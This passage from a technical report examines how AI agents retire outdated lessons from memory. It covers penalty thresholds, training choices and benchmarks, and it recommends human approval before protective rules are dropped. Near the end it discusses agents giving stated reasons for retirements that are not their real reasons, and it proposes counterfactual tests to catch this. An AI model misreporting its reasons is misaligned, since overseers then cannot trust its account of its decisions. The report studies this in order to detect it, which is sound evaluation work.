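Archiving lowers the threshold because the agent can undo a mistake. If archiving reduces $F$ from 1 to 0.25, the threshold falls to about 6%.

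For a protective rule, the penalties are reversed. Wrongly dropping the rule about asking before deleting email might carry a penalty of 100, while keeping it unnecessarily carries a penalty of 1 for wasted questions. The threshold is then $100/101$, or about 99%, so an agent that is 95% sure the rule is obsolete should still keep it. If the trainers used the same penalties for every lesson, the agent would learn to drop such a rule when it was only 20% sure the rule was obsolete.

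The choice changes again if the agent can test the lesson. Suppose a test always gives the right answer and carries a penalty of 0.2. With the ordinary lesson's penalties, testing is better than keeping the lesson when $p$ is above 5%, and better than retiring it when $p$ is below 80%. At 20%, keeping and retiring both carry an average penalty of 0.8, four times that of the test. For the protective rule, testing is best when $p$ is between 20% and 99.8%, provided the agent can test safely.

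A reward with the right penalties can still produce the wrong behavior if stale lessons are too common in training. Suppose an error message is four times as likely when a lesson is stale as when it is sound. If half the training lessons are stale, as in a set of matched pairs, the message raises the probability of staleness to 80%. If only 5% of lessons are stale in actual use, the same message raises it to about 17%, below the 20% threshold. The model would have learned to retire lessons it should keep. Trainers can correct this by giving the unchanged histories more weight.

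In simulated histories, the trainers know which lessons are stale because they made the changes themselves. They could penalize a bad choice about a lesson as soon as the agent makes it, which would avoid most of the difficulty of tracing later results back to that choice. But they would then have to estimate all the harm from each choice in advance, whereas running later tasks can reveal harm that nobody thought of.

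### When a fixed rule or a prompt is enough

An operator can read a fixed rule and change it the same day. Training takes longer. Ouyang and colleagues needed about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors to train on the household tasks alone. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a trained policy may delete safety-critical information, may not transfer to other kinds of task, and makes choices that are hard to explain.

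Yu and Hu's simulation provides the most direct comparison with fixed rules. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible choices, knowing the future | 142.6 |
| Trained on long-term results, can revise each memory repeatedly | 101.5 |
| Compress everything | 83.4 |
| Hand-tuned rule | 78.0 |
| Trained on long-term results, can change each memory once | 64.1 |
| Keep everything | 29.3 |
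| Guided only by the next episode | 10.6 |
| Delete everything | −2.6 |
| Rule based on recency | −5.3 |

The best trained policy beat the best fixed one by 18.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.7 to 31.2. Two simple rules beat the other learned policies, so training with too short a horizon, or without a chance to reconsider, can produce a policy that does worse than an untrained rule. The simulation assigned fixed success rates to compressed and merged memories, and real models may behave differently.

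Prompting is easy to try. Zhang and colleagues' prompt for science experiments told the model when each lesson was written and let it delete outdated ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' household tasks, a small model had a success rate of 61.2% with a small trained curator, 53.1% with the same curator untrained, and 50.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a prompted curator. When Gemini also carried out the tasks, the success rate was 80.2% with the trained curator and 79.3% with the prompted Gemini, a difference well within the variation between runs. Newer models might not need the training.

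An alternative to reinforcement learning is imitation, in which a model copies a stronger model's decisions. In Yan and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, a judge accepted 58.8% of answers after imitation of GPT-5, compared with 62.7% after reinforcement learning with GRPO and 57.5% with PPO. With a Qwen model, GRPO beat imitation by 0.4 points. These scores combine writing, updating, deleting and answering, so they are better evidence for training memory managers in general than for training the decision to retire a lesson.

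Developers can also train a small controller and leave the language model unchanged. Yu and Hu's policy is a tiny neural network that reads features such as a memory's age, its size and whether it conflicts with another memory. The controller in *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) learns a table of values for a few situations, such as when the agent is repeating the same action. An operator could let such a controller archive ordinary lessons while the surrounding software blocks it from retiring protective rules without approval.

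## Testing whether agents retire the right lessons

An agent can err by keeping a stale lesson or by retiring a sound one. To count these errors, a tester has to know which lessons went stale and when. The tester of a simulation knows this from having made the changes, but in a working deployment someone has to find out.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stale lessons | Share of stale lessons still in use at the end | The agent still follows 2 of 10 stale lessons |
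| False retirements | Share of sound lessons that the agent retired | The agent drops 5 of 100 sound lessons |
| Detection delay | Uses between a lesson's going stale and the agent's noticing | The login service changes, and the agent follows its March note four more times |
| Recovery | Uses between the return of the old conditions and reinstatement | The old service comes back, and the agent restores the note after two deployments |
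| Task score | Success compared with two reference agents | See below |

An average delay is misleading if it leaves out the lessons the agent never retires. Suppose an agent retires nine stale lessons after five uses each and is still following a tenth after 500. The average delay is 5 uses without the tenth lesson and at least 54.5 with it. A test can measure recovery only if the old conditions return during it, as they did in the TEPA experiment.

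One reference agent for the task score is the no-memory baseline. The other has the same memory but learns of each change as it happens. If their success rates are $S_{\text{none}}$ and $S_{\text{told}}$, the tested agent's position between them is

$$\frac{S-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{told}}-S_{\text{none}}}.$$

If the two reference agents succeed 60% and 90% of the time, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time scores 0.5. One that succeeds 50% of the time scores −0.33, which means its memory does more harm than good. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) uses a similar scale, with perfect memory at the top. The scale becomes unreliable if the two reference agents do almost equally well.

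### Opposite errors in one score

Suppose a test contains ten stale lessons and ten sound ones. An agent that retires all of them and an agent that retires none would both judge half correctly. *TRACE* avoids this problem by scoring the retention of valid information separately from the rejection of invalid information.

Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Steps into One* how much a combined score can hide. They tested stored shortcuts that answer a multi-step question in one step, and edited the underlying facts during the test. Some agents judged each shortcut with a vote counter, which adds a point for each success and subtracts one for each failure. By the end, two kinds of counter had left 50% and 47% of 156 stale shortcuts in use, while a CUSUM-based detector had left 2%. The mean delay was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the detector.

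For one model, the counters scored 27.0 and 26.7 on a combined measure of cost and errors (lower is better), while the researchers' own method, without notice of changes, scored 25.3. The counters saved model calls by using new shortcuts without a trial period, which offset much of the harm from stale answers.

### When only a few lessons are stale

Suppose a memory store has 200 lessons, 10 of them stale. A detector finds 80% of the stale lessons and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

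| | Retired | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 stale lessons | 8 | 2 |
| 190 sound lessons | 9 or 10 | 180 or 181 |

More than half of the lessons the detector retires are sound. It still classifies 94% of the stored lessons correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify about 95% correctly. On a test set with 100 stale and 100 sound lessons, the same detector would retire 80 stale lessons and 5 sound ones, so 94% of its retirements would be correct. A balanced test set can make a detector look much safer than it will be in use.

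Whether the agent should retire these lessons automatically depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake. With the penalties from the training example, 4 for keeping a stale lesson and 1 for losing a sound one, automatic retirement avoids a total penalty of 32 and adds about 9.5. With the penalties for protective rules, 1 and 100, it avoids 8 and adds 950. Automatic archiving is therefore reasonable for ordinary lessons, but retiring a protective rule needs a person's approval.

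A second, independent check with the same error rates, such as a trial login on the staging server, would confirm about six of the eight stale lessons as stale and would wrongly label, on average, 0.5 sound lessons as stale.

Repeated use makes false alarms more serious. If the detector runs every week and wrongly flags different lessons each time, it will have flagged 40% of the sound lessons after ten weeks. Even with no false alarms on DriftBench's 599 controls, the true rate could be 0.5%, or about one of these 190 lessons per run.

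An operator can also test a retirement policy before adopting it. Vinayaka compared deleting lessons with keeping them all on 102 questions at each of six levels of labeling error, then used the better policy on another 102. Choosing the policy this way gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting. The gain over always deleting is small, and the operator needs correct answers to the trial questions.

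### Benchmarks that follow agents over time

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, built chains of related tasks from three sources:

- The command-line part has 89 tasks, each in four or five versions. In one, the agent always has to publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch rules change.
- The software part has 50 chains of real changes from 12 projects.
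- The preference part has 505 multiple-choice questions about simulated users. One user likes hard hikes, avoids them after an injury and later prefers easy trails.

The table gives average scores for eight models, with and without EvoMem, a log of changes to the agent's memory. A chain counts as solved only if the agent gets every step right, except in the software part, where the score is the share of the chain completed before the first failure.

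| Part | Steps | Chains | Steps with EvoMem | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 43.6% | 21.5% | 46.0% | 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% | 10.0% | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| Preferences | 47.3% | 40.0% | 49.0% | 43.2% |

The low chain scores are weak evidence that change itself makes agents fail, because one failure of any kind makes the whole chain count as failed. If an agent had an independent 43.6% chance of solving each of five versions, it would complete only 2% of the chains.

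The software part also includes regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that should still work. With EvoMem, the share of attempts that broke something fell from 9.1% to 6.3% across three models. These tests check the code, not the agent's memory, so an agent could lose a sound lesson, work out the answer again and still pass.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, which measures four ways an agent can get worse after deployment. The agent may lose facts when it rewrites its notes, similar entries may crowd out the right one, the agent may give an outdated value, or a new model may damage the notes when it replaces the old one. In the main test, simulated users talk to the agent over 50 sessions. Some facts change repeatedly, such as a user's coworking space. Others, such as the name of the user's nutritionist, stay the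 same and serve as controls.

The table gives the losses for five of the ten memory systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Accuracy lost on facts still stored | Outdated answers about changed facts | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of raw history | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0% |
| Notes the model manages | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18% |
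| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0% |

Consolidating, which repeatedly rewrites a short memory, rarely gave outdated answers but lost nearly all the facts the test checked. MemoryOS lost none of them but usually gave an old value for facts that had changed. The third measure favors systems that lose facts, because it doesn't count an answer as outdated if the agent has lost the fact. Zhu and colleagues stress that no system was best on all four measures, though with this model SimpleMem was within eight points of the best on each.

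They also found that agents did worse when they had to use a fact in a task than when they were asked for it directly. An agent might name the nutritionist correctly when asked but leave a placeholder when drafting an email to that person. Tests of lessons should therefore have the agent do the task, not only describe how it would do it.

Continual-ARC tests whether an agent can reuse a rule it has worked out. Each of 25 ARC-AGI puzzles appears eight times with new grids, sometimes after long gaps. The agent receives a penalty of one unit for each worked example it requests and each wrong answer, and 16 if it fails. The no-memory baseline is the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

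GLM-5.3 Flash stored a rule in words for every puzzle, but when it returned to a puzzle, it saw the rule only 40 out of 154 times. Its software, prime-agent, displayed six stored entries each time and chose them before the next puzzle was revealed. The agent therefore saved little. Once it had met every puzzle, it used 13.6% of the budget on each one it solved, compared with 17.5% when its memory was wiped. In a later test on the same puzzles with new grids, memory reduced budget use by 25% compared with the baseline. The reduction rose to 74% when Lenton and colleagues told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it and reuse it.

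A tester who looks only at results could conclude that the agent had retired its rules when they were still in the store. The tester should therefore also record which lessons reach the model.

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses SeqMem-Eval to examine what happens to an agent's memory during a long sequence of tasks. On APIBench, a set of programming questions, a memory system called G-Memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 64.5% to 80.8% over the sequence. On held-out questions of the same kind, the model scored 67.5% with the final memory and 67.8% with none. On household tasks with another model, Agent Workflow Memory finished 3.5 points above the no-memory baseline, but its running average had fallen 22.9 points from its peak. Easy tasks at the start may account for part of such a drop, so a tester should compare it with the baseline's drop on the same sequence.

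Dong and colleagues also measure forgetting by retesting earlier tasks as the memory changes. Let $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_t$ be the results on one task after 0 to $t$ further updates, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Forgetting on that task is

$$\max(a_0,\dots,a_t)-a_t,$$

and the score for the whole sequence is the average over its tasks.

Suppose an agent fails a task, solves it after ten updates and fails it again after twenty. Its score is the same at the start and the end, but its forgetting is 1, because the formula compares the final result with the best one.

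Chance failures can also count as forgetting under this measure. If an agent always has a 50% chance of solving a task, its expected forgetting is 0.25 with two tests and 0.44 with four. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally grew over longer stretches, but some of that growth may come from the larger number of tests.

The four benchmarks leave a gap for anyone studying retirement.

| Benchmark | Lessons or facts | Do the right answers change? | Sound controls |
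|---|---|---|---|
| EvoArena | Lessons about software work, and preferences | Yes | Regression tests for code, but none for individual lessons |
| AgingBench | Facts | Yes | Facts that never change |
| Continual-ARC | Lessons | No | Every rule stays sound |
| SeqMem-Eval | Lessons and past examples | No | Every task stays the same |

Continual-ARC and SeqMem-Eval can show that an agent has lost sound lessons, but they would not penalize an agent for never retiring anything. AgingBench tests for both errors, but only with facts. None of the four evaluations counts both the stale lessons an agent keeps and the sound lessons it wrongly retires from the same store.

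### Checks in a working deployment

The most direct check is to run the same task with and without a lesson, as Tang and colleagues did. If a stale lesson has cut success from 90% to 50%, about 17 runs with the lesson and 17 without give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it has cut success from 70% to 60%, the tester needs about 350 of each for the same chance. With 17 runs of each, testing all 200 lessons would take 6,800 runs, while testing only the 17 or 18 lessons that a detector had flagged would take about 600.

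Zhou, Rong and colleagues spread this extra computation over ordinary work by comparing stored answers with fresh reasoning on a random sample of tasks. For coding tasks, their method used 17% more model calls than always reasoning afresh, and about 85% of the comparisons showed no difference. Such comparisons can't reveal harm that appears months later. If the lesson is a protective rule, the runs without it have to take place on a copy of the system.

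Planting known changes is the best way to measure detection delay. An operator could replace the login service on the staging server and count how many deployments pass before the agent notices. Some planted updates should leave the login unchanged, so that the test also catches false retirements. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for explicit requests to forget, scoring each one against a control. The operator has to build and maintain a realistic copy of the system, and even then the sample will be small. If an agent notices 16 of 20 changes, its true detection rate could be from about 58% to 92%. The result also doesn't show how often real changes happen or whether they are as easy to notice as the planted ones.

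Replaying old tasks shows whether the agent has lost something it could once do. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that after agents adapted to one set of software tasks, SWT-Bench, they could solve almost none of the tasks in an earlier set, SWE-bench. To replay a task, the operator has to save it with its files and a way to judge the result. The replay should use the current version of any system that has changed, because the stale note about the login service will pass if the operator restores the version from March.

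A lesson stored as code allows a kind of replay that takes less work. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent can run such a rule against its recorded history and look for mismatches, which it can't do with a rule in prose. Finding no mismatches shows only that the rule fits the recorded history.

People can also review a sample of retirements. At ten minutes each, 20 reviews take a little over three hours. These reviews can reveal false retirements but not missed stale lessons, so reviewers should also sample the lessons still in use. In the 200-lesson example, about 182 lessons remain after the detector runs, and two of them are stale. A random sample of 50 has a 52% chance of containing neither, so reviewers should concentrate on lessons that could do serious harm.

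Finally, the agent can log a reason for each retirement. EvoMem records the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence for each change that revises or overwrites a memory. This takes extra writing and storage but makes a mistaken retirement easier to find and undo. The log has no entry for a stale lesson that the agent never questioned.

### How far to trust the results

Synthetic changes tend to be larger and cleaner than real ones. In the main test by Zhou, Rong and colleagues, the edits made most affected shortcuts fail nearly every time, and their detector left 2% of the stale ones in use. They also tested real changes from 1992 to 2016 in Wikidata, a public database. In a typical year, only 3.3% of the answers a shortcut covered had changed. The detector then left 37% of the stale shortcuts in use, and the counters left 84%. Even so, the counters were 3.5 points more accurate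 than one version of the researchers' method, because a slightly outdated shortcut was often better than fresh reasoning. A test with only dramatic changes would overstate both how well detectors work and how urgent retirement is.

Announcing the changes makes a test easier too. Zhou, Rong and colleagues varied the share of edits that they announced.

| Edits announced | Stale answers per 10,000 questions, relying on notices | With a detector as well |
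|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

The instructions for EvoArena's command-line tasks include the new requirements, so an agent can succeed without noticing that an old lesson conflicts with them. Changes in the STALE benchmark are harder to notice because Chao and colleagues never state them. A useful test would include both stated and unstated changes, with separate results for each.

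The grading can also go wrong. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) found that a language-model judge ranked six memory systems differently from a score based on shared words, though one system, A-Mem, only moved between fourth and fifth place. Judging retirements is harder, because a language model can't tell from a well-written explanation whether the login service really changed. A test deployment avoids this problem.

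Simple grading rules need checking as well. An early version of Vinayaka's grader accepted answers that began with "UNKNOWN" if they mentioned the right value later. After Vinayaka corrected it, a person who graded 120 answers without seeing the grader's verdicts agreed with it on 118.

An agent's stated reason for retiring a lesson may not be the real one, and none of the four benchmarks tests this. For example, an agent might write that it retired the March note because of an announcement about the login service, even though it would have retired any note that old. A tester can copy the memory store from just before the decision, remove the announcement and let the agent decide again several times. If the agent still retires the note nearly every time, the announcement wasn't necessary for the decision. The tester can then restore the announcement and give the note a recent date to see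 whether its age affected the decision. This takes a few dozen short runs per decision, so it suits a sample of important retirements. The result can still be ambiguous, because the announcement and the note's age might each have been enough alone.
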